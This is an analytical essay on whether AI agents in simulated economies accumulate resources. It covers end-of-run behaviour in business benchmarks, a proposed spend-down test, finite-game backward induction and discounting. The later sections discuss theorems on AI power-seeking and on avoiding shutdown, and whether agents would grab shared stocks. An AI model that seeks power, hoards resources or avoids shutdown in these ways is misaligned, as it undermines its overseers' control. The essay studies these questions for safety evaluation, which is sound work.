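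Holding on to cash was a poor way to finish this test with a lot of it. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less and wait, and its best run ended with $70,620. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as the agent paid for customers and product development, and the profits came much later. A cautious agent could therefore look acquisitive while doing badly at its assigned goal of accumulating cash.

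Chen and colleagues also ran a shorter, 50-day version and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. No model finished above its starting balance. The researchers conclude that most models coordinate decisions poorly even towards a short-term goal.

The length of the run may be part of the explanation. Customers pay every 30 days, and research projects take days or weeks to improve the product, so much of a 50-day run may belong to the end phase, and the best plan might be to spend very little. Chen and colleagues do not estimate how much a well-run company could have earned in 50 days, so it is hard to tell whether the agents managed badly or had too few profitable things to do. They also do not report whether the agents invested a smaller share of their money than in the long version, which would have shown whether the nearer end affected their plans.

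### What agents do as the end approaches

Published trajectories contain a few signs of agents winding down. On day 469, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast its cash through the final weeks under several assumptions about how many customers would leave. The plan cut weekly spending on operations from $35,000 to $28,000, then $14,000, then $7,000. Such cuts make sense when there are few renewals left to win, but they could also reflect a shrinking customer base that needs less support.

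GPT-5.6 Sol reduced its customer base to zero by day 420, leaving 80 days without subscription income. It may have deliberately chosen to collect cash instead of keeping customers, and done so too early, or it may have decided that customers cost more to keep than they paid. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers around the middle of the run, after switching from growth to collecting cash. Neither agent was clearly responding to the run's end on day 500.

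The winning program did not change its behavior near the end. As long as it had more than $100,000, it spent $6,950 a day on development and advertising, through the last day. Stopping this spending 30 days before the end would have saved at most about $209,000, or 1.3% of its final balance. An agent can therefore get an excellent score while ignoring the end, and would gain very little by handling it perfectly.

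Timing matters more in the board-game economy of *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), where language models trade resources, run "converters" that turn some resources into others, and bid for new colonies and technologies. Each player's final score is a weighted sum of the resources they hold, including score tokens, which typically have the highest weight. Converters have no weight of their own. The formula for valuing a position mid-game also includes the output its converters should still produce, and this part shrinks to zero at the last step.

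A good player therefore buys productive assets early, lets their output build up and turns it into score late in the game. Feng and colleagues describe poor long-term investment as a major failing of the agents. In their example, an agent conserved its resources and made sensible-looking choices each turn, but finished weakly, largely because it had bought too few productive assets at the start and had little capacity to produce score late in the game. They illustrate the pattern with one trajectory and do not count how often it occurred.

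The agents also paid more than the listed value for ships, the currency used in auctions. One agent gave three units of industry, with a listed value of 3, for a ship with a listed value of about 1. Feng and colleagues treat this as an error. Early in the game it may not be, because a ship might win a valuable colony, but after the last auction a ship is worth only its listed value. The recorded examples do not show when in the game the trades took place.

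None of these studies measures restocking or investment against the number of days left. A drop in activity towards the end would not show that agents were responding to the deadline, because an agent might also stop ordering goods after losing track of its task. Almost every model in the first Vending-Bench became less active over time, and sales stopped on average after 13% to 82% of the run, depending on the model. In *MerchantBench*, a simulation of an online shop that lasts 365 days and scores final net assets, agents sometimes gradually stopped acting.

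Chen and colleagues have released the full record of every run, so anyone could check whether development spending falls in the last two months. Comparing those months with the same days of a longer run would show whether the approaching end caused any drop.

### The spend-down test

Since a holdings rule makes accumulation the goal, a researcher looking for unprompted accumulation might try the opposite design: announce the end, make leftovers worthless and see whether the agent runs its stock down to zero. An agent that wants resources only for what they can buy should do so. If it does not, the argument continues, it must value holding them. Written out in full, the argument depends on several premises:

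1. The agent knows when the last step comes and believes it.
2. Nothing it keeps will count, or be of any use, afterwards.
3. It can still buy something it wants.
4. No rule or habit keeps it from spending.
5. It plans well enough to act on all this.
6. It keeps a large part of its stock anyway.

Only if all six hold does it follow that the agent values holding resources for their own sake.

The agent's belief about when the episode ends is the hardest to check, and even a little doubt can lead it to keep resources. An agent with the logarithmic rule that sees a 10% chance of one more step after the announced end does best to keep about 9% of its stock, because having nothing left at that step would be disastrous under that rule. With the same doubt, an agent with the linear rule would spend everything. A leftover balance may therefore reflect both doubt and caution, so a researcher should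 vary how firmly the end is announced. If the balance shrinks as the announcement becomes more credible, the agent was probably keeping a reserve in case the episode continued.

The tests described above all violate the second premise, because cash or some other holding counts at the end. Changing the score alone would not fix them, because they also give the agent nothing to consume. A vending business can buy stock and advertising, but these are investments, which an agent has no reason to want near the end. The windfall recipients in the simulated Nepalese town may also have had nothing to consume. A fair test needs to offer something the agent has a clear reason to want at the time, such as points for each unit spent.

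Even then, a language model might hold back from spending because training taught it to be careful with money. People who give an assistant a budget usually prefer that it not use up whatever is left at the end, and a model may have learned to treat a balance as somebody else's. To test this, the researcher can tell the agent that the money is its own and will otherwise disappear, or replace the money with tokens that the model doesn't associate with money. A large change in behaviour would suggest that the agent was holding back because of a norm about money.

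An agent that fails to connect its early choices with the final score, as in the SidConArena example, may also fail to notice its last chance to spend. An agent that does nothing also ends with unspent resources. One remedy is for the environment to spend the whole stock at the last step unless the agent acts to keep it, so that a leftover balance at least requires a choice. A single-step practice episode would show whether the agent understands that unspent resources are lost.

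An agent that passes the test might still value its holdings. In the toy economy with linear salvage, the agent gets 0.9 for each unit it keeps, but it spends everything because it gets 1 for each unit it spends. Spending down to zero shows only that the agent valued spending more than keeping. To measure how much it values keeping resources, the researcher would have to lower the reward for spending step by step until the agent stopped spending.

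### Why retired people keep their wealth

Economists have argued about a human version of this test for decades. In Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg's life-cycle model from the 1950s, people save while they work and spend their savings in retirement. Many retired people, especially richer ones, spend their wealth much more slowly than the simplest form of the model predicts, and some die with a lot left. They may have a bequest motive, meaning that they want to leave money to somebody. They may also be saving as a precaution, because they do not know how long they will live or what care they will need. In terms of the spend-down test, a bequest motive makes leftovers count, while people saving as a precaution do not know when the last step will come.

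One early way to test for a bequest motive was to compare parents with people without children. In *Savings of the Elderly and Desired Bequests* (1987), Michael Hurd found that American parents ran down their wealth no more slowly than people without children, which he took as evidence against an important bequest motive. But people without children may also want to leave money to someone. In *To Leave or Not to Leave* (2007), Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton therefore estimated the motive without assuming that only parents have it, and concluded that about three quarters of elderly single people have a bequest motive.

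In *Why Do the Elderly Save?* (2010), Mariacristina De Nardi, Eric French and John Bailey Jones explained saving in old age mostly as a precaution. In their data on single American retirees, out-of-pocket medical costs rose steeply with age and income. The risk of living long and needing expensive care could explain much of the saving by better-off retirees.

Precautionary saving is hard to distinguish from saving for a bequest, partly because the same dollar can serve both purposes. As Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes pointed out in 2002, money set aside for an emergency becomes an inheritance if the emergency never comes. Wealth records alone therefore cannot separate the two motives, so later researchers looked for choices that could, and Lee Lockwood (2018) used insurance. People who save only to protect themselves should be keen to buy long-term care insurance and annuities,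 which pay an income for life, yet most American retirees buy neither. Lockwood found that a bequest motive fits their saving and their lack of insurance much better than precaution alone. People who want to leave a bequest lose less by relying on savings for protection, because any money they don't need can go to their heirs.

In *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* (2011), John Ameriks and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary prize between a fund for their own long-term care and a fund for their heirs, so that no dollar could serve both purposes. The answers suggested a widespread wish to leave bequests and a strong wish to avoid publicly funded care.

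A sandbox economy could offer an agent a similar choice. Shortly before the announced end, the agent could divide its stock between purchases, a reserve it can use only if the run continues, and a balance that stays on display but can never be spent. Putting resources in the reserve would suggest that the agent doubts the run will end as announced. If the agent had shown in practice rounds that it understood the options, choosing the display balance would be better evidence that it values holding resources.

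## How a known end undoes cooperation over shared resources

Even with a known end, a lone agent has good reason to save at earlier steps, because what it saves will still be there later. An agent that shares its stock with others cannot count on that, so a known end can stop accumulation from the first step.

### A stock with two owners

Two agents share a stock of 100 units. In each of ten rounds, either agent may claim the whole stock. If both claim it in the same round, they split it equally. If neither claims it, the stock grows by half. Each agent wants as many units as possible for itself, and anything unclaimed after round ten is worthless.

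In round ten both agents claim the stock, since waiting brings nothing. If the stock is S in round nine and both agents wait, it grows to 1.5S and they split it in round ten, getting 0.75S each. An agent that claims while the other waits gets S. If the other agent claims, claiming as well brings 0.5S and waiting brings nothing. So both claim in round nine, whatever each expects the other to do. In round eight they know that the stock will not survive round nine, so waiting is again worth at most 0.75 times the current stock. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both agents claim the stock in round one.

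Each gets 50 units. If both had waited until round ten, the stock would have grown to about 3,844 and each would have received 1,922, about 19 times the starting stock. A sole owner would have waited and taken all 3,844.

A sole owner who waits gets all the growth. When two agents share the stock, one that waits risks the other taking everything, and even if both wait, each gets only half of the larger stock. An agent that fully trusted the other to wait one more round would still take everything now unless waiting more than doubled the stock. With ten agents, the stock would have to grow more than tenfold. Dividing the stock into private halves at the start would solve the problem, because each agent would then leave its 50 units alone until round ten and end up with 1,922.

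### The prisoner's dilemma, the chain store and the centipede

Game theorists usually study this logic in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In one laboratory version, each player gets 51 points if both cooperate and 39 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 63 and the cooperator gets 22. Defecting therefore earns a player more points in any single round, whatever the other player does.

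Over ten rounds, cooperation might seem worthwhile because the other player can return the favour. But no favour can follow round ten, so both defect there. Since nothing they do in round nine can change that, they defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the start. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, note that every Nash equilibrium of the game leads to defection in all rounds. (A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.)

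Reinhard Selten's 1978 chain-store game applies the argument to threats. Rosenthal (1981) gives the rules in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. A chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If the rival enters, the chain can tolerate it, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them nothing.

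In the twentieth and last town, a price war cannot scare anybody else off, so the chain tolerates the rival, and the rival enters. The nineteenth rival can foresee this and enters too. By the same reasoning all 20 rivals enter, and the chain earns 40. If it had fought the first three and frightened off the other seventeen, it would have earned 85. Even eleven price wars would have been worth it if they had kept the last nine rivals out. This result is called the "chain-store paradox" because intuition suggests that the threat should work until late in the game. The chain's reputation for toughness is a kind of stock that the chain gives up income to build, and the stock loses value as fewer towns remain.

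Rosenthal's paper also introduced a game later called the centipede game. Two players take turns to stop the game or pass. A player who passes loses a little if the other stops at the next move but gains if the game lasts longer. At the final move of Rosenthal's version, the second player can stop for 11 points, leaving the first with 7, or pass, which gives each of them 10. The second player prefers 11, so the first player expects to get 7 and stops one move earlier, when each would get 8. The second player foresees that and stops one move before that, for 9. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so the first player should stop at once.

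### What the argument assumes

The argument for the repeated prisoner's dilemma relies on three premises, each of which can fail: it is common knowledge which round is last, it is common knowledge that both players are rational, and the one-round game has only one equilibrium. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

In a ten-round prisoners' dilemma, a player can be sure of defecting in round nine only if it expects the other player to treat round ten as the last. To be sure of defecting in round eight, it must also believe that the other player expects it to treat round ten as the last, and each earlier round adds another layer of expectation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium.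 A researcher who wants an announced end to have its full effect should therefore announce it publicly, because agents told in private may doubt that the others know it.

Players' rationality is hard to guarantee. Rosenthal asked people to imagine that a very sensible stranger would choose between two outcomes: they get $1 million and the stranger gets $1, or both get nothing. Most said they would take some smaller sum for certain rather than rely on the stranger's choice. Rosenthal concluded that nobody can predict other players' moves with certainty, and he showed how small doubts add up in the centipede game. If the player at the final move passes by mistake 10% of the time, the player one move earlier loses less on average by passing. Rosenthal assumed that players make more mistakes when less is at stake. Under this assumption, the chance of passing is 22% at that earlier move and about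 36% at the move before it. Further back, it reaches 100% before we get to the first move. The exact figures depend on an error formula that he offered only as an illustration.

Kreps and colleagues showed that a small doubt can sustain cooperation even if nobody makes mistakes. In their main model, one player thinks there is a small chance, δ, that the other can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's previous move. If the other player is actually selfish, defecting against a cooperator reveals this, and both then defect for the rest of the game. The selfish player therefore does better to imitate tit-for-tat while many rounds remain, and its opponent has good reason to cooperate too. They proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. A longer game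 therefore adds rounds of cooperation, much as a longer episode adds steps before the end phase of a single agent's investment.

The limit is too loose to be much use for short games. With the payoffs above and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, the proof guarantees that the selfish player will imitate tit-for-tat only while at least 99 rounds remain, though in practice cooperation may last much longer. In an example from the paper, a player who is certain to face tit-for-tat should defect only in the last round, but the formula guarantees cooperation only until the last ten rounds.

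The doubt may even concern what the players know about each other. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which both players know that one of them is selfish, but that player is not sure the other knows. The selfish player cooperates in the hope of hiding its selfishness, and its opponent pretends to be deceived because both then earn more.

But if the players' only doubt is about how one of them values the outcomes of a single round, they still defect throughout. Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, point out that models of this kind need a specially chosen type of player for each game, such as a chain store that always fights new competitors. The theory therefore explains how cooperation could survive a known end, but does not predict whether a particular group of agents will cooperate.

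In the shared-stock game, waiting can be the better choice even if an agent thinks there is only a 2% chance that the other will leave the stock alone until round ten, and otherwise expects it to grab at once. On average, grabbing in round one yields 51 units, while planning to take everything in round nine yields 51.3. In a four-round game, the chance would have to be about 29% for a similar plan to be worthwhile, because the stock has less time to grow. However, the other agent may reason in the same way and plan to grab in round eight.

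The last premise fails if agents have something to coordinate on at the end. Suppose that after round ten the two owners can start a joint project that gives each of them 700 units if both join. An agent that joins alone loses a small amount and gets nothing. It is an equilibrium for both to join, and also for both to stay out. The agents can therefore agree that they will join only if neither has taken the stock early. In round nine an agent could take the stock of about 2,563 units, but it would lose the project. Waiting brings 1,922 from the stock and 700 from the project, or 2,622 in total, so both agents wait. Kreps and colleagues note of a similar case that cooperation arises only if each side expects it of the other.

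### How people play when they know the last round

People cooperate much more than backward induction predicts, though they usually stop near the end. The most thorough evidence comes from Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 212 students at New York University and told them how many rounds each match would last. Each student played 20 or 30 matches of four or eight rounds, with a randomly chosen partner for each match. The "easy" payoffs were the ones given above. Under the "difficult" payoffs, a player who defected against a cooperator got 87 points and the cooperator got 5.

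| Payoffs and length | Trust needed | Cooperation in first round, matches 1–15 | Cooperation in first round, matches 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, matches 1–15 | Cooperation in last round, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
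| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |

"Trust needed" refers to a simple choice between two plans: always defect, or cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for good. It is the chance of meeting a partner with the second plan at which both plans pay equally well. In a match of H rounds, it equals

ℓ / ((H − 1) + ℓ − g),

where g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are multiples of the 12 points by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Under the easy payoffs, g is 1 and ℓ is about 1.42.

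Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game required the same trust. First-round cooperation rates in the two games were statistically indistinguishable. The eight-round game should have had a higher rate if people cooperate in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it.

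Earlier experiments had produced opposite results. Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had people play 25 matches of ten rounds and estimated the round in which each player intended to first defect. The average fell from round 9.2 in the thirteenth match to round 7.4 in the last, as backward induction suggests. In Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the first defection came later with practice, in round 1.5 in the first match and round 5.5 in the twentieth.

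Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and concluded that many people at first switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, but learn with practice to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on. This removes stray defections early in the match. In the easy eight-round game, 57% of play fitted this pattern in the first match and 89% in the last. At the same time, players gradually learn to start defecting in an earlier round. Among pairs that got past the first round in that game, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier with every ten matches.

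To see where this might lead, the researchers fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more matches. In the easy eight-round game, some cooperation survived 1,000 matches, though it was still declining. In the other three games it soon fell below 10%. Cooperation was more stable in a much longer experiment by Andrew Mao and colleagues (2017), in which 94 participants played up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty weekdays. Participants began to defect earlier in each match, but cooperation had mostly levelled off by the end of the first week. About 40% of them never defected first, even when this greatly lowered their payoffs. With so many patient players, a selfish player would have good reason for considerable doubt that its partner was selfish too.

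Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly by sometimes replacing a participant's partner with a computer that played tit-for-tat. Cooperation was highest when the chance of meeting the computer was 50%, and lowest when people changed partners after every round and could not build a reputation. This fits the model, although a player who often meets tit-for-tat has good reason to cooperate even without trying to build a reputation.

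Results from the centipede game are similar. In a 1992 experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, fewer than 10% of players stopped at the first move, even after ten games. Two later studies tested chess players, who might be expected to follow backward induction more closely, and reached very different results. Levin and Zhang can fit both results by assuming that the players held different beliefs about how naive their opponents were. That is plausible, but they inferred the beliefs from the same choices they wanted to explain.

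These experiments are only a partial guide to sandbox economies. A prisoner's dilemma offers the same payoffs in every round, so nothing accumulates, and an agent that goes through a single episode can't practise over many matches as the students did. The students' first match may be a better comparison. Depending on the game, 44% to 57% of them cooperated in its first round and 14% to 26% in its last. Cooperation varies even more among language models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports last-round cooperation in ten-round games of 57% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

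Cooperation also depends on how quickly agents can respond. When Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea (2012) let people change their choices continuously instead of once per round, people cooperated much more, because a defector had little time to gain before the other player reacted. Reacting quickly would not help the owners of the shared stock, since the first to grab it takes everything.

### Which kinds of accumulation depend on cooperation

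Saving from a private stock and buying a machine that nobody else can take do not depend on cooperation. The owner gets the full return on waiting, whatever other agents plan to do in the last round. Trades in which both sides hand over goods at the same time are also safe, because they benefit both sides even in the last round.

Credit can collapse when agents know which round is last. Suppose one agent lends another 10 units for a repayment of 12 in the next round, and nothing forces the borrower to repay. The borrower may still repay to keep its access to future loans. But a loan due in the last round gives it no such reason, so a lender who foresees this will refuse to make that loan. The borrower then has nothing to lose by defaulting on the loan before it, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier loan. Deposits have the same weakness, because the saver must trust whoever holds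 the money to return it. If the simulation's code collects debts and returns deposits automatically, both lending and saving can continue until close to the end.

Common stocks such as fisheries and forests have the same problem as the stock with two owners, unless somebody limits what each agent can take. Only some joint projects have this problem. Embrey and colleagues list team production with unobservable effort among the situations that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, because each member gains by leaving the work to others. But if a bridge is useless until two agents have each paid their share, and each values the finished bridge at more than its own last instalment, both can have good reason to pay even in the last round.

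A sandbox economy with a known end could have plenty of private saving and no lending. In a world like Zhang and Shang's, where agents transfer energy to keep one another going, announcing the end might stop loans but leave private saving largely intact. The absence of lending would then be weak evidence of whether the agents wanted more resources.

Grabbing is just as easy to misread. Any agent that wants units for later use might empty a shared store in round one if it expects others to grab first, so this behavior alone doesn't show that the agent is acquisitive. A researcher could check by dividing the store into private accounts and running the episode again. An agent that grabbed only because it expected to lose its share should now leave that share to grow.

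## Discounting and how far ahead an agent looks

An agent may save little even when it foresees no end to the episode, because it gives later rewards less weight than present ones. The size of this discount determines whether a stock in the toy economy grows or shrinks.

### Exponential discounting

Under exponential discounting, the usual form in reinforcement learning, each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the same discount factor γ. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 counts as 0.95 if it comes in the next step, 0.60 if it comes ten steps from now and 0.36 after twenty. The weights of all steps, starting with the present one, add up to

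1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

This sum, called the effective horizon, is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. It is only a rough count of the steps that matter, because the weights never reach zero. With γ = 0.95, the steps after the twentieth still carry 36% of the total weight.

A discount factor also means little unless we know how long a step lasts. If a step is a year, an agent with a factor of 0.95 gives a reward one year away 95% of its full weight. If a step is a day, the same factor reduces that weight to less than a hundred-millionth.

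Discounting, unlike an ending, affects an agent's decision in the same way at every step. Suppose the earlier machine costs 10 units and yields 2 in every later step, the run never ends, reward is linear and idle money does not grow. For an agent with γ = 0.95, the later steps have a total weight of 19, so the machine is worth 38 units and the agent buys it. For an agent with γ = 0.80, the total weight is 4, so the machine is worth only 8 units and the agent does not buy it. Each agent would make the same choice at step 1,000, so there is no end phase.

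If the episode has a known end, discounting lengthens the end phase. With γ = 0.90, the machine is worth buying only if at least eight steps remain, compared with six without discounting.

### When a discounting agent accumulates

Suppose the toy economy goes on forever and reward is logarithmic. Backward induction has no last step to start from, so we need another way to find the best plan. Let V(w) be the highest discounted return the agent can get from a stock of w. It has to satisfy

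V(w) = max over c of [ln c + γ V((1 + g)(w − c))],

because the best return from here consists of the present reward and the discounted best return from the next stock. Try a solution of the form V(w) = A ln w + B, where A and B are constants. Setting the derivative to zero gives

c = w/(1 + γA).

If we put this back into the equation, ln w appears A times on the left and 1 + γA times on the right. So A = 1/(1 − γ), and therefore

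c = (1 − γ)w.

The agent spends the same share of its stock, 1 − γ, at every step. It keeps the share γ, which then grows at the rate g, so the next stock is γ(1 + g) times the present one. The stock grows only if γ(1 + g) is greater than 1. With growth of 10% and a starting stock of 100, this gives:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Share spent each step | Change in stock per step | Stock after 50 steps |
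|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1% | +8.9% | about 7,100 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 5% | +4.5% | about 900 |
| 0.909 | 11 steps | 9.1% | 0 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 10% | −1% | about 61 |
| 0.50 | 2 steps | 50% | −45% | practically 0 |

A small difference in γ has a large effect here. The agent with a factor of 0.95 starts out spending 5 units, while the agent with a factor of 0.90 starts out spending 10. After 13 steps the more patient agent is spending more than the other, and its stock keeps growing while the other's declines.

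The undiscounted agent with a known end had the same threshold of 11 steps. With n steps left it spends 1/n of its stock, while an endless discounting agent spends 1 − γ, which is one divided by its effective horizon. With 20 steps left, the undiscounted agent therefore spends 5%, the same as an endless agent with γ = 0.95. One step later it has 19 steps left and spends a little more, while the discounting agent's effective horizon is still 20 steps.

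The condition depends on the environment as much as on the agent. An agent with γ = 0.90 runs its stock down when savings grow by 10% a step, but builds it up by 8% a step when they grow by 20%. At 3% growth, even the agent with γ = 0.95 slowly gets poorer. So if two models are tested in different sandbox economies and only one accumulates, the reason may be a difference in the return on saving. To compare the models, a researcher has to give them the same return.

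### An agent that never spends

If reward is linear in the amount spent, γ = 0.95 and resources grow by 10% per step, a unit spent now is worth 1 and a unit kept for one more step is worth 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, so the agent waits. It faces the same comparison at every later step, so it never spends anything and never earns any reward.

Whatever step the agent picks for spending, the next one would be better, so no best plan exists. An agent that always takes the better option never spends, which is the worst possible result, even though its arithmetic is correct. The same problem appears in the philosopher John Pollock's puzzle about EverBetter Wine, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that keeps improving and has to decide when to drink it. With γ = 0.90 the problem disappears, because a unit kept is worth only 0.99 of a unit spent now, so the agent spends its whole stock at once.

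In the accounts of a sandbox economy, an agent caught in this puzzle would look the same as one that values wealth for its own sake, since both hold a balance that grows forever. The spend-down test could tell them apart, because the agent that was only waiting for a better time to spend would pass it.

Diminishing returns also end the waiting. If growth slows as the stock gets larger, the agent with γ = 0.95 saves until another unit kept would grow by less than about 5.3%. It then spends anything that would raise the stock above that level.

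### How the power-seeking theorems depend on γ

The discount factor is part of the measure of power that Turner and colleagues use. The power of a state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of (best return from s − reward at s).

Subtracting the reward at s leaves out what the agent receives for the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into an average per step.

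They work this out for an agent whose reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent is switched off and can never leave that state, its power is 1/2. If it has two states to choose from and can stay in either, its power is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random draws. In another room, also with two states, the agent can stay only in the one where it starts and must come straight back from the other. Its power there is

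(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

This is close to 0.67 for a very short-sighted agent, 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.58 for γ close to 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead loses nothing by being unable to stay, so the difference between the two rooms matters only to an agent that looks further.

Some of the theorems hold for every discount factor. They show that most reward functions favour an action with more options. Here "most" means that when any reward function's rewards are shuffled among states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer. The two counts can be equal at γ = 0, but for γ strictly between 0 and 1, more versions favour an action that offers strictly more useful options. But the theorems apply only if the futures available to the agent after one action contain an exact copy of those available after the other. Turner and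 colleagues acknowledge that few environments meet this condition.

Their results for more realistic environments assume γ = 1, meaning that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run. Rewards earned on the way don't affect that average, which depends only on where the agent ends up. Being switched off is usually only one of many places to end up, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player that dies is stuck on one final screen, while a player that survives can still reach thousands of other configurations.

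This reasoning may fail for short-sighted agents. Suppose that an agent receives a reward of 0.9 in every later step if it is switched off, since the off state can have a reward like any other state in this framework. The alternative is to walk for ten steps without reward and then receive 1 in every step. An agent that maximises average reward takes the walk, because ten steps without reward don't change an average over infinitely many steps. For an agent with γ = 0.95, the delay reduces the value of the better rewards to about 60% of what it would be if they started immediately, so the agent chooses to be switched off. It would take the walk only if γ were above about 0.9895.

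Turner and colleagues proved that their measure of power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left for later work the question of whether most reward functions also make that action optimal. They describe one environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, adds theorems on how incentives carry over from one discount rate to another and extends the theory to decision-makers that are not optimal.

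### From avoiding shutdown to gathering resources

None of these theorems is about accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for this step, and he considers two ways to supply one.

An agent that wants to keep its options open might want resources so that it can do more and so that people cannot limit its options. Thorstad, drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, replies that disempowering people may also close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

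The theorems show that agents seek power, but only in the sense of being well placed to achieve their goals. An agent that wants to save the whales would seek power in this sense. Even if resources are a form of power, we can't infer from this how much the agent would take from others.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent's behaviour by counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent can count sheep but from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem that holds for every discount factor implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps agents would go there, which would give us an easy way to keep them harmless. But a sophisticated agent might notice that all these states are much alike, and in that case the number of states open to an agent is not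 a good guide to what it will do.

These objections are convincing against the inference to catastrophe, but less so against a modest claim about saving, which doesn't depend on counting reward functions. In the toy economy with logarithmic reward and 10% growth, every agent with γ above 0.909 builds up its stock. This result holds only if the resource grows when left alone and the agent is rewarded for spending it. An agent rewarded only for standing in a particular spot would have no use for a stock, however farsighted it was. The toy economy also has nobody who loses anything when the agent saves.

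### Hyperbolic discounting

People do not usually discount at a constant rate. Their choices fit a hyperbola better, in which a sum x that arrives after a delay d has the present value

x/(1 + kd).

A higher k means steeper discounting. Ross, Kim and Lo note in *LLM economicus?* (2024) that Richard Thaler was among the first behavioural economists to suggest this form in 1981, and that many studies have since confirmed it.

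Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its preferences as time passes. Suppose k is 0.05 a day, and the choice is between $50 today and $100 in 30 days. The later sum is worth $40 now, so the agent takes the $50. If both payments are 60 days further off, the $50 is worth $12.50 and the $100 is worth $18.18, so the agent prefers to wait. It keeps this preference until the smaller payment is ten days away, then switches to the $50. An agent that discounts exponentially never does this, because moving both payments by the same number of days multiplies both values by the same factor.

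Such an agent can sincerely plan to save and then spend instead. In the ten-step toy economy with linear reward, let k be 0.2 a step, and suppose an extra unit will arrive at step 9. The agent can spend it on arrival or hold it until step 10, when it will have grown to 1.1 units. At step 1, spending it on arrival is worth 0.385 and holding it is worth 0.393, so the agent plans to hold it. At step 9, spending it is worth 1 and holding it is worth 0.917, so the agent spends it. A researcher who asked for the agent's plans at the start would have wrongly classed it as a saver.

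No single discount factor describes a hyperbolic discounter. An exponential curve fitted to its choices over a few days gives the distant future almost no value, while the hyperbolic curve declines much more slowly. With k = 0.0016 a day, a payment ten years away keeps about 15% of its value under the hyperbolic curve. It would keep 0.3% under an exponential curve that matched the hyperbolic one over the first day.

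### How language models choose between money now and money later

A hyperbola also closely fitted GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and sums from half to thirty times as large, due in one to sixty months, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. Among models that answer consistently enough to produce a curve, the hyperbola fits larger models better. A close fit does not show how patient a model is, because a hyperbola can be steep or shallow.

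Published results conflict on how steeply models discount. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people, made up of 27 choices such as $31 today or $85 in seven days. The estimated discount rate k was 0.0016 for Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, and 0.0025 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The benchmark for people is 0.013, so by this measure the models are much more patient. At the human rate, $100 due in a year is worth about $17 today, compared with $63 at a rate of 0.0016.

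For the two Qwen models, Rios-Sialer and colleagues then raised or lowered the later sum in each of the 27 questions until the model's answer switched, up to a limit of 20 times the immediate sum. Each switching point gives a separate estimate of k.

| Model | k from the questionnaire | Questions with a switching point | Median k | Mean k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
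| Qwen3-4B, reasoning before it answers | not reported | 10 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answers | not reported | 12 of 27 | 0.046 | 0.086 |

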